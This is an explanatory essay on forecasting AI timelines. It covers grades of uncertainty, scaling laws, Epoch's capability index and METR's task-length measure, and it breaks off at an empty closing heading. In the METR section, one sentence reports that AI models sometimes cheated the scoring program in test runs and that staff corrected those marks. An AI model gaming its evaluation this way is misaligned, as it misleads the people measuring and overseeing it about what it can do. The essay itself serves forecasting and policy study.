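# Are AI timelines a matter of risk, of scenarios or of deep uncertainty?

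## What a timeline question asks and how uncertainty is graded

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Governments use them when setting policy, investors when placing money, and AI companies when planning research. Many of the estimates concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has several rival definitions, most of them describing a system that can do most of the work people do. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, expert forecasts for AGI moved from around mid-century toward the near term in the five years to early 2026. Forecasters still disagree about the date and about what kind of answer anyone can give: a date with probabilities, a short list of scenarios,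 or a plan that relies on neither.

### The parts of a timeline question

A proper timeline question names a milestone, which is the capability or effect to be dated, and a test that decides whether it has arrived. "When will AI be able to program?" is too vague to answer, because AI systems already write programs and the question does not specify how well they must do it. The forecaster also needs a model of progress that connects the present to the milestone. The model may be an elaborate simulation or just a line drawn through past results. The resulting forecast is a date or, more usefully, a probability distribution, which spreads the chance of arrival over many dates.

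For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model behind the forecast extrapolates measures such as how much AI speeds up those engineers. The forecast is conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so if development were deliberately slowed, the forecast would no longer apply, but it wouldn't be proved wrong.

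In August 2026 Eli Lifland's median date for this milestone was January 2030, which means even odds of arrival before or after. A planner given only that date would miss how wide the distribution was. Lifland put a one in ten chance on arrival before June 2027, ten months after publication, and another one in ten on arrival after October 2070. Brendan Halstead's median was only a year earlier than Lifland's, but Halstead was 90 percent sure of arrival by January 2050, two decades before the equivalent date in Lifland's forecast.

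The most likely year comes before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their *AI 2027* scenario in the year they then thought most likely, and many readers took that year for their median. They later added a note saying that their medians had been somewhat later.

The choice of milestone can matter more than any of this. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

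### Risk and uncertainty

The usual way of sorting such answers goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) kept the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Risk requires a group of similar cases with a known spread of outcomes, which can be calculated, as with dice, or taken from records, as with house fires. In Knight's business example, a champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share of them will, and books the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such record, because the decision is too unlike earlier ones for a tally of them to be much use.

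The arrival of AGI is more like Frank Knight's example of a manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory than his example of champagne bottles, which burst at a known rate. It has no precedent, and Sarma and colleagues conclude that historical analogies are of limited value.

Knight qualified the distinction, however. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* allows for every gradation between a well-sorted insurance class and a unique judgement, and treats both extremes as ideals that are hardly ever reached in practice. The manufacturer still forms a view of how likely the estimate is to be right, and acts on that view. Even for unique questions, a record can be built by counting how often the same person has judged correctly across many subjects. Knight also thought that someone facing a single, isolated decision has no practical reason to care whether the uncertainty is measurable. These passages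 offer some support to forecasters who reject any grading of uncertainty and hold that a wide enough probability distribution covers every case.

### The levels

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) replaced Knight's two categories with a scale. The scale runs from complete certainty to total ignorance, two limits that nobody reaches, and grades what people know about four aspects of a problem: the future world, the system model, the outcomes and the weights that different people place on those outcomes. For a timeline question, the future world is everything outside the planner's control that affects progress, such as investment, chip supply and regulation. The system model describes how those factors determine AI capability, and the outcome is the arrival date. The weights don't affect the date, but they greatly affect how people should respond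 to it.

| Level | Future world | System model | Outcomes | A timeline question of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear enough | One, with no element of chance | A single estimate | When will a leading AI company next release a model? |
| 2 | Several, with probabilities | One, with chance built in | A range with stated confidence | When will the length of software task that AI can finish double again? |
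| 3 | A few plausible ones, no probabilities | A few alternatives | A limited range | When will an Automated Coder arrive if investment grows, levels off or collapses? |
| 4a | Many plausible ones | Many alternatives | A wide range | When will AI be able to take over every occupation? |
| 4b | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | When will a discovery that nobody has imagined overturn present methods? |

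The timeline questions are illustrations, and several forecasters would move some of them up or down.

Level 1 covers short-term matters in which the past is a good guide, such as mail delivery. People know they could be wrong but see no need to measure by how much. Model releases are close to this level. Sarma and colleagues count four leading laboratories that released major models within 25 days in late 2025, so a planner can expect the next release "within weeks" and doesn't need a more precise estimate.

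At Level 2 the analyst trusts one model, and that model includes chance. Marchau and colleagues give the example of choosing a line in a supermarket. A set of scenarios also belongs here if people have reason to believe the probability given to each one. The doubling question in the table rests on work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured in human working time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, revised their estimates of how long this length takes to double. Daniel Kokotajlo went from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. They read the same data in the same way and ended up two weeks apart, which is about as much disagreement as one should expect at Level 2.

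At Level 3, people can list the futures that matter and prepare for them without a forecast, as a driver does by keeping an umbrella in the trunk. This works only if the list is good, and Marchau and colleagues warn that scenario writers tend to stay close to business as usual. A timeline can be written as a scenario without being a Level 3 matter. *AI 2027* is a scenario with two endings, but it treats the date as a Level 2 matter, since it was written by people who held probability distributions over dates at the time.

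At Level 4a people can still put some bounds on the future, but many futures and many models are plausible. The automation of every occupation depends on robotics, wages, law and what customers will accept, as well as on the abilities of AI, and each of these needs its own model. Level 4b is recognised ignorance. It covers "black swans", Nassim Taleb's name for extreme events that nothing in the past pointed to. Knight had already allowed for events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. A timeline question is barely possible at this level because there is no milestone to name. Level 4b is useful mainly as a warning that a list of futures drawn up at 4a may leave out the one that happens.

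Putting percentages on a question is not enough to place it at Level 2. In November 2026, less than three months after the August forecasts, the same group reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that METR's latest estimates implied AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They acknowledged that the most aggressive of their own model-based distributions had given a speed-up of that size by November a chance of less than 4 percent. Events with a 4 percent chance sometimes happen even when the model is sound, and if that is all this was, the question can stay at Level 2. But the forecasters also considered whether their parameters or the structure of the model had been at fault, and reached no firm conclusion; doubt about the structure belongs further down the table.

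Other work numbers the levels differently. *Deep Uncertainty*, a 2013 encyclopedia entry by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, sets out five levels. Its Level 3 covers futures that people can rank from more to less likely without giving them probabilities, and its Level 4 covers futures that people cannot rank. Its Level 5 corresponds to 4b on the 2019 scale. The ranked level is useful for AI timelines because someone may think arrival in the 2030s is more likely than arrival in the 2060s but not be willing to defend any particular odds. That person knows more than Level 3 of the 2019 scale allows for and less than its Level 2 requires.

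### Two routes to deep uncertainty

The two parts of Level 4 together make up deep uncertainty. The standard definition comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) by RAND's Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who took the phrase from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow. On their definition, uncertainty is deep if the analysts "do not know", or the people who must decide together "cannot agree on", any of three things: the right model of the system, the probability distributions for its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. A shorter version in RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* leaves out the third. That version suits timeline questions better, since two people can agree on a date for AGI and disagree about whether to welcome it.

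"Do not know" and "cannot agree" are separate conditions, and either is enough for deep uncertainty. The first can apply to an analyst working alone. Perhaps nobody knows, for instance, how much faster research will go once AI does most of it. More evidence may resolve this, although Walker and colleagues point out that new knowledge sometimes reveals uncertainties no one had noticed.

People who disagree about timelines may each feel well informed. In August 2026 Kokotajlo was 90 percent sure that an Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's 90 percent date was October 2070. Each had a probability distribution, but a committee of the two would not have one unless they agreed on a rule for combining their views. Evidence may not help much, because Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very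 different conclusions. Lempert and colleagues warn that such disagreement can leave a conventional analysis in gridlock before it has compared any policies.

The level of a timeline question therefore depends on who has to act on it. An investor who answers to nobody can adopt one probability distribution and treat the question as Level 2, while a legislature with the same evidence may be at Level 4.

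### What the placement decides

A hypothetical example shows what changes from level to level. An agency can fund one of two safety programmes. The quick one finishes in June 2027 and the slow one in January 2030. If it finishes before an Automated Coder arrives, the quick programme has a value of 1 and the slow one a value of 3. Otherwise, its value is zero.

At Level 2 the agency multiplies each programme's value by its chance of finishing in time. On Lifland's August distribution the quick programme scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the slow one 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the slow one is the better choice. On Kokotajlo's distribution the quick programme is the better choice. It has a better than even chance and scores more than 0.5, while the slow one has little more than one chance in ten and scores between 0.3 and about 0.4. This is the "predict-then-act" approach, in which the agency forecasts first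 and then chooses the policy with the best expected result. It gives a clear answer if the agency knows whose forecast to trust.

At Level 3 the agency lists two futures, arrival in 2028 and arrival in 2040, and assigns no probabilities to either. The quick programme yields 1 in both. The slow one yields nothing in the early future and 3 in the late one. One common rule is to choose the programme with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what a choice yields and the best available result in that future. The slow programme's worst regret is 1 and the quick programme's is 2, so the rule selects the slow one. If the agency insists on getting something in every listed future, it has to choose the quick one. Marchau and colleagues mention both standards, the smallest regret and an acceptable result across the scenarios. To choose between them, the agency still has to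 judge which failure it can accept, even though it uses no probabilities.

At Level 4 the agency cannot trust its list of futures, and perhaps cannot agree on the values 1 and 3 either. Marchau and colleagues recommend a different approach here, "monitor and adapt". The agency starts with steps that make sense in many futures, watches how things develop, and changes course as it learns. It might begin both programmes on a small scale and decide in advance what evidence would lead it to move money between them. Sarma and colleagues suggest such triggers for governments. Planners should revise any assumption that there is plenty of time if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Forecasts still help the agency build scenarios and choose what to watch.

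Google DeepMind has adopted something close to this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that a broad range of timelines is plausible, including the arrival of a high grade of AGI before the end of the decade. Its reasons are that existing forecasts vary widely, which closely matches "cannot agree", and that the development of technology is hard to forecast, which closely matches "do not know". It concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach, with safety measures they can apply whenever the need arises, alongside foundational research that may take many years to produce results.

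Grading uncertainty too low or too high does harm. The planners of the Channel Tunnel between England and France treated a Level 4 problem as if it were Level 2. They relied on passenger forecasts, and most of the studies left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferries. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, traffic had still not reached the predicted level. Grading uncertainty too high throws away information. In the parallel dispute over climate scenarios, some researchers object that when experts withhold probabilities, people who know less supply their own. Methods for deep uncertainty also take time and money, and Marchau and colleagues judge that they bring little benefit over prediction when the uncertainty is well understood or the decision-maker has few options. An agency that must commit its whole budget today and cannot revise the decision gains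 very little from a plan to monitor and adapt, however uncertain the date is.

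## The case for forecasting from computing power and scaling laws

People who put dates and probabilities on advanced AI often start from computing power, because outsiders can count it. Companies spend money on chips, and running those chips for months provides training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. More training compute and better algorithms make the model's predictions more accurate, and more accurate models can do more. A forecaster who accepts every step of this argument can use companies' spending plans to predict a level of ability. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by Epoch AI, calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress". Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps public databases on AI models, chips and data centres. Sarma and colleagues are cautious about AGI dates, but they agree that some of these inputs have real predictive value.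 They argue that compute trends follow from hardware economics, that investors are risking their own money, and that scaling laws have so far been regular.

The evidence gets weaker along the chain from spending to useful ability. The figures for spending and chip sales are measurements, and those for training compute are estimates. Researchers link compute to prediction error with a curve fitted to experimental results. Forecasters then assume that lower prediction error means more useful ability, and they support this assumption by measuring ability separately.

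### From spending to training compute

Most of the rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. The range for training compute and the fall in running costs come from a summary of findings by Epoch AI. The software figure is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026. The last row uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single scale of model capability.

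| Quantity | Change per year | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | ×5 (90% interval: ×4 to ×6) | since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | ×2.5 | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | ×1.49 | since 2023 |
| Software efficiency: the fall in compute needed for a given capability | ×10 (80% interval: ×2 to ×50) | February 2026 |
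| Cost of running a model that reaches a given score | falls 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score | 2026 |
| Best ECI score | +14 points | since September 2024 |

The hardware figures are consistent with one another. The cost of a frontier training run grows by a factor of about 3.5 each year, and a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance as the year before. The product is about 5.2, close to the annual growth in training compute. Part of the extra cost pays for longer runs, as Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 (90% interval: 1.3 to 1.5). Spending on computing power is also still growing. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and related infrastructure between July and September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year and OpenAI's by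 a factor of 3.

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of new chips. This is possible because the leading companies use only part of the world's AI compute and can take a larger share. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, they can keep increasing their share for a few years, after which growth in their compute would depend on total chip production.

The fivefold rate has held up reasonably well as a forecast. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended growth of 4 to 5 times a year as the baseline, and the 2026 estimate is still 5. But the newer estimate is an average that includes the earlier years, and less data supports its most recent part because companies often keep their training compute secret. A year after its release in July 2025, Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10²⁶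 operations. On the trend, a run about five times as large should have appeared by then. Either someone has trained such a model without disclosing enough to estimate its size, or growth has slowed. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model.

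### From compute to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the model's size, the amount of its training data or its training compute.

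Modern work on these laws goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). It trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along a smooth curve over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and details such as the network's depth and width hardly mattered. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) then showed that a different ratio of data to parameters gets better results from the same compute. The general pattern has survived. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained ordinary language models as a baseline and found that both the loss and the best model size again followed approximate power laws.

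In the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives, the law is

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is training compute. L∞ is a floor that more compute cannot lower, since some text is unpredictable. The rest, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks.

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year for three years, reaching 125 times its starting level. With an exponent of 0.05, the reducible loss falls by about 21 percent, since 125^(−0.05) ≈ 0.79. If the loss starts at 2.5 and the floor is 1.0, the reducible part falls from 1.5 to 1.18 and the whole loss falls to 2.18. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises from about 8 percent to about 11 percent. This improvement is modest for such a large increase in compute, but it is predictable.

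How predictable the loss is depends on the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues obtained 0.050 by fitting the whole loss, with no floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor can make the exponent look less than half its actual size. One set of training runs in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gave 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one. A more flexible fit to the same runs gave about 0.115 for small models and only 0.032 for large ones. In the example of three years of fivefold annual growth, an exponent of 0.065 would mean a fall of 27 percent, and 0.032 a fall of 14 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model that need not hold outside the range of the experiments. Those three years of growth cover about two orders of magnitude, which is a short extrapolation compared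 with the eight that Kaplan and colleagues tested.

### Better algorithms and effective compute

This step also depends on training methods, because a better method reaches the same ability with fewer operations. Forecasters therefore multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency and call the product effective compute. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, effective compute grows 50-fold a year. After three years, the reducible loss in the example is then down 44 percent, instead of the 21 percent from compute alone. It is down 29 percent at the low end of Ho's interval and 56 percent at the high end. The conversion to loss is rough because most estimates of software progress rely on benchmark scores rather than loss.

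Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used three families of Llama models to separate the contributions of compute and software to AI progress. Meta had used one training recipe within each family, so the differences in capability showed the effect of compute alone. The researchers attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to software. They estimated that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 6 a year, but estimates from the three families ranged from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14), which is a factor of nearly 3 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also puts the factor at about 3.

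It is also unclear what these estimates measure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew 10 times a year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient. Ho doubts that changes in design explain that much and suspects that better training data accounts for a large part. Another part may come from methods that help more at larger scale. In one experiment Ho cites, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If software gains depend on scale, a slowdown in compute would also slow software progress, which undermines forecasts that project the two separately and multiply the results.

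### Reinforcement learning and inference

The original scaling laws describe models that learn by predicting text. Since late 2024, companies have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good results, and into inference, the running of a finished model. Reasoning models learn by reinforcement to work through a problem, and they use extra inference compute on each answer.

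There is less evidence on how these forms of compute scale. Khatri and colleagues (2025), whose results Epoch AI cites, found that better reinforcement-learning algorithms change the slope of the training curve, so their benefit also depends on scale. Early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the training compute that other models used to reach the same scores on some science and mathematics tests. But companies release so little information about the compute they use after initial training that Ho sees no reliable way to estimate how fast this compute is growing.

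Inference is easier to observe from outside. Epoch AI estimates in its listing for November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. *The Price of Progress* finds that the running cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, which is near the bottom of the range in the table. A forecast based on training compute alone would miss these gains.

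Together, the changes appear to have sped up progress. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures of capability rose two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for earlier ones. All three are weighted towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth measure gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

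### From prediction error to capability

The scaling law does not predict which tasks a model will be able to do. The loss is an average over a huge amount of text, so a fall from 2.5 to 2.18 could come from better grammar, wider knowledge or sounder reasoning. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure abilities directly, but each covers a narrow range. Scores stay near zero while a benchmark is too hard, climb steeply, and then level off near 100 percent, often within a year or two, so past scores on one benchmark are a poor guide to later years.

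The ECI joins many benchmarks into one long scale. Ho and colleagues assume that each model has a single capability and each benchmark a single difficulty, and that

score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and s is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If it is one unit better and the slope is 2, it scores 88 percent. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known results, originally 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that overlap with both.

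The scores are calculated without release dates or training compute, so the method does not build in the roughly straight line that appears when researchers plot the best scores against time. In the 2025 paper, the frontier rose 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Epoch AI rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, which makes 0.55 units roughly 13 points. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year before them. Extending the line gives about 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. In an early test of this projection, GPT-6 Astra took the lead in mid-September with 166, almost exactly on the line.

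The ECI fills part of the gap between loss and ability. Epoch AI also fits a curve from the ECI to each benchmark, so a forecaster can turn a future ECI score into expected results on named tests. Predicting how well a model will do real work from its test results is harder. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and that no single number captures what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that used images. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met its standard for an employee.

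*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a forum post, tries to relate the scale to human performance by adding human scores and splitting capability into four kinds. On "fluid intelligence", AI would pass the top human groups in 2027 and 2028 if the trend continued in a straight line. But four of the ten runs of the statistical model placed the human groups slightly differently, which shifted such dates by a few months to years.

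### How far ahead the chain reaches

Forecasts of compute are most reliable for about the next two years, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about that long to build and sites that will open in 2028 are already under way. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest site known in November 2026. It also expects the broader trends in compute and cost to last through 2030, but that forecast rests on judgements about investment and power supply, since much of the construction has yet to begin.

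A scaling law can be used as far ahead as the compute forecast, provided the exponent holds and companies keep training models in much the same way. Software progress is harder to forecast, because even its present rate is uncertain, with the top of Ho's interval 25 times the bottom. For the ECI, a year or so seems a reasonable limit. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year, because reasoning models arrived just then. When they extended their trend three years, to October 2028, and converted the result into the length of task a model can finish, they got 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

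Even a perfect forecast of compute might not be enough to predict when AI will reach a milestone, since compute can be necessary for advanced AI without being sufficient. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so a good deal of the improvement came from other sources. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, or training data for jobs where results are hard to check, more chips may not provide it.

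Forecasters can reply that the other ingredients have tended to come with compute. In the experiments Ho describes, most of the efficiency gained over older designs came from just two changes, the Transformer and the new ratio of data to parameters, and both help more at larger scale. Reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Researchers also need large runs to learn which ideas work, because many that look good in small experiments fail in big ones. The ECI already reflects the combined effect of compute, data and ideas, so a forecaster who extends it only has to assume that this combined effect will keep growing at the same pace.

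This is a good reply for forecasts of average scores over the next year or two. It is less convincing for a milestone such as the Automated Coder, which may not arrive until the last necessary ingredient is in place. To predict its date from the ECI, a forecaster must also decide at what score a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, which scaling laws can't determine.

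## The case for forecasting from the length of tasks AI can finish

METR measures capability by the time a skilled person would need to do the same work, which is a more familiar unit than the ECI's points. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. A forecaster who can state a milestone as a task length only has to extend the trend to that length and read off the date. The AI Futures Project called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

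### From human timings to a trend line

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to do self-contained tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29 percent of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used for most of 2026 had no usable timings. METR relied on an expert's estimate for each of these.

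AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff also look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program, and correct those marks.

For each model METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that the ECI uses, to relate the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

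log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. A more able model has a higher α, and β sets how sharply p falls each time t doubles. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and, for illustration, a β of 0.7. The curve gives it a 33 percent chance on an eight-hour task, 67 percent on a two-hour task and 80 percent on a one-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

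The last step is to plot the horizons of successive leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizon estimates, like the ECI, do not use release dates, so the exponential growth is not built into them.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. Their success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. When GPT-5 had a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares models with people who are new to the project, such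 as a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who already knows the code would often be quicker.

METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, but it adds less information than it seems to. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explained that a single curve with two parameters has to fit both short and long tasks. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not got worse at any task.

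### Successive doubling times

METR has published three main sets of results, and the doubling time depends on the tasks and on the years that the trend covers.

| Published | Task suite | Models in the trend | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First suite | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | 228 tasks | since 2019 | 6.5 months |
| January 2026 | 228 tasks | since 2023 | 4.3 months (interval: 3.5 to 5.3) |
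| January 2026 | 228 tasks | since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | New suite with longer tasks | recent frontier models | about 3.6 months |

A horizon that doubles every 7 months grows 3.3-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. The three trends from January 2026 use the same task suite, apart from a few readings for the oldest models, so the differences among them suggest progress sped up. That fits with other measures, on which reasoning models have also improved faster.

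Some of the change came from the tasks, though. When METR replaced its first suite in January 2026, the doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, mostly because the estimates for old models fell and those for new models rose. The estimated horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had no strict rule for choosing them, and it acknowledged that the new trend measures a slightly different quantity.

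METR later corrected the January figures because it had made a mistake with regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise in the data. In March METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of earlier models by less, which makes the trend somewhat less steep. A cut of 20 percent is about a third of a doubling, so it delays a forecast by six weeks at the January rate.

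### Why readings above 16 hours were unreliable

By early 2026, METR had few tasks left that the leading models failed. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs the model to fail a good number of tasks near that length. The January suite had just 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest would take a person about 30 hours. People had completed timed runs on only five of the 31, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

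With so few long tasks, small differences in results have a large effect on the estimated horizon. Suppose a model's success rate at the top of the range rises from 50 to 56 percent, or two more tasks out of 31. On the illustrative curve with a β of 0.7, the horizon grows by nearly 30 percent if the whole curve shifts to match. METR's intervals were wide even for shorter horizons. In January, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

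METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the suite as nearly saturated, and in April *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that the chart might soon be obsolete. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. From then until November, forecasters who used the METR trend knew that the best models were near or above 16 hours, but not how far above.

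METR responded with a new suite of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports results that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to The Information's account of these results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

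A rough calculation with the older reading supports this rate. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 5.3 hours, and GPT-6 Astra was leading the ECI by mid-September 2026. Going from 5.3 hours to a 40-hour week takes 2.9 doublings, which over ten months is one every 3.4 months. The two readings come from different suites, so the close match may be partly luck.

### From a week to a year

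Suppose the frontier horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, and a milestone needs a model with a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. The horizon must grow 50-fold, which takes about 5.6 doublings (2^5.6 ≈ 50). These would take about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 40 months at 7 months per doubling. The next table adds horizons of one work month (167 hours) and ten years of work.

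| Task length the milestone needs | Doublings from 40 hours | Arrival at 3.6 months per doubling | Arrival at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 2.1 | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | July 2029 | February 2032 |

The best argument for forecasting from time horizons is that large measurement errors shift the forecast date only slightly, because horizons grow so fast. If the true horizon in November 2026 was 2.3 times higher or lower than 40 hours, the error is 1.2 doublings. That moves the date by about 4 months at the fast rate and 8 at the slow one. Even a tenfold error moves it by only a year at the fast rate.

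Uncertainty about the milestone widens the range of forecast dates much more. If a forecaster does not know whether the milestone requires AI to finish month-long or ten-year tasks, the required task length is uncertain by a factor of 120, or 6.9 doublings. This adds about two years to the range at the fast rate and four at the slow one. METR cannot narrow this range by testing more models, because the required length depends on how people work and on what the milestone is for.

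Reasonable estimates of the time horizon needed for the Automated Coder milestone could range from a month to many years. METR counts something as one long task only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks. If engineers at an AI company mostly do work that divides into pieces of a month or less, a one-month horizon might be enough for the company to prefer its AI to its engineers. But a team also keeps a large system working for years, and its members remember why they built it as they did. If the company needs that, the milestone might require a horizon of many years.

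The forecaster also has to decide how reliable the AI must be. On the illustrative curve, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a milestone that requires 80% success arrives two doublings later than one that requires 50%, or about 7 months at the fast rate. For 99% success, the delay would be 6.6 doublings, or about two years, if the curve held that far out. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. But it expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend.

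### What the reanalyses change

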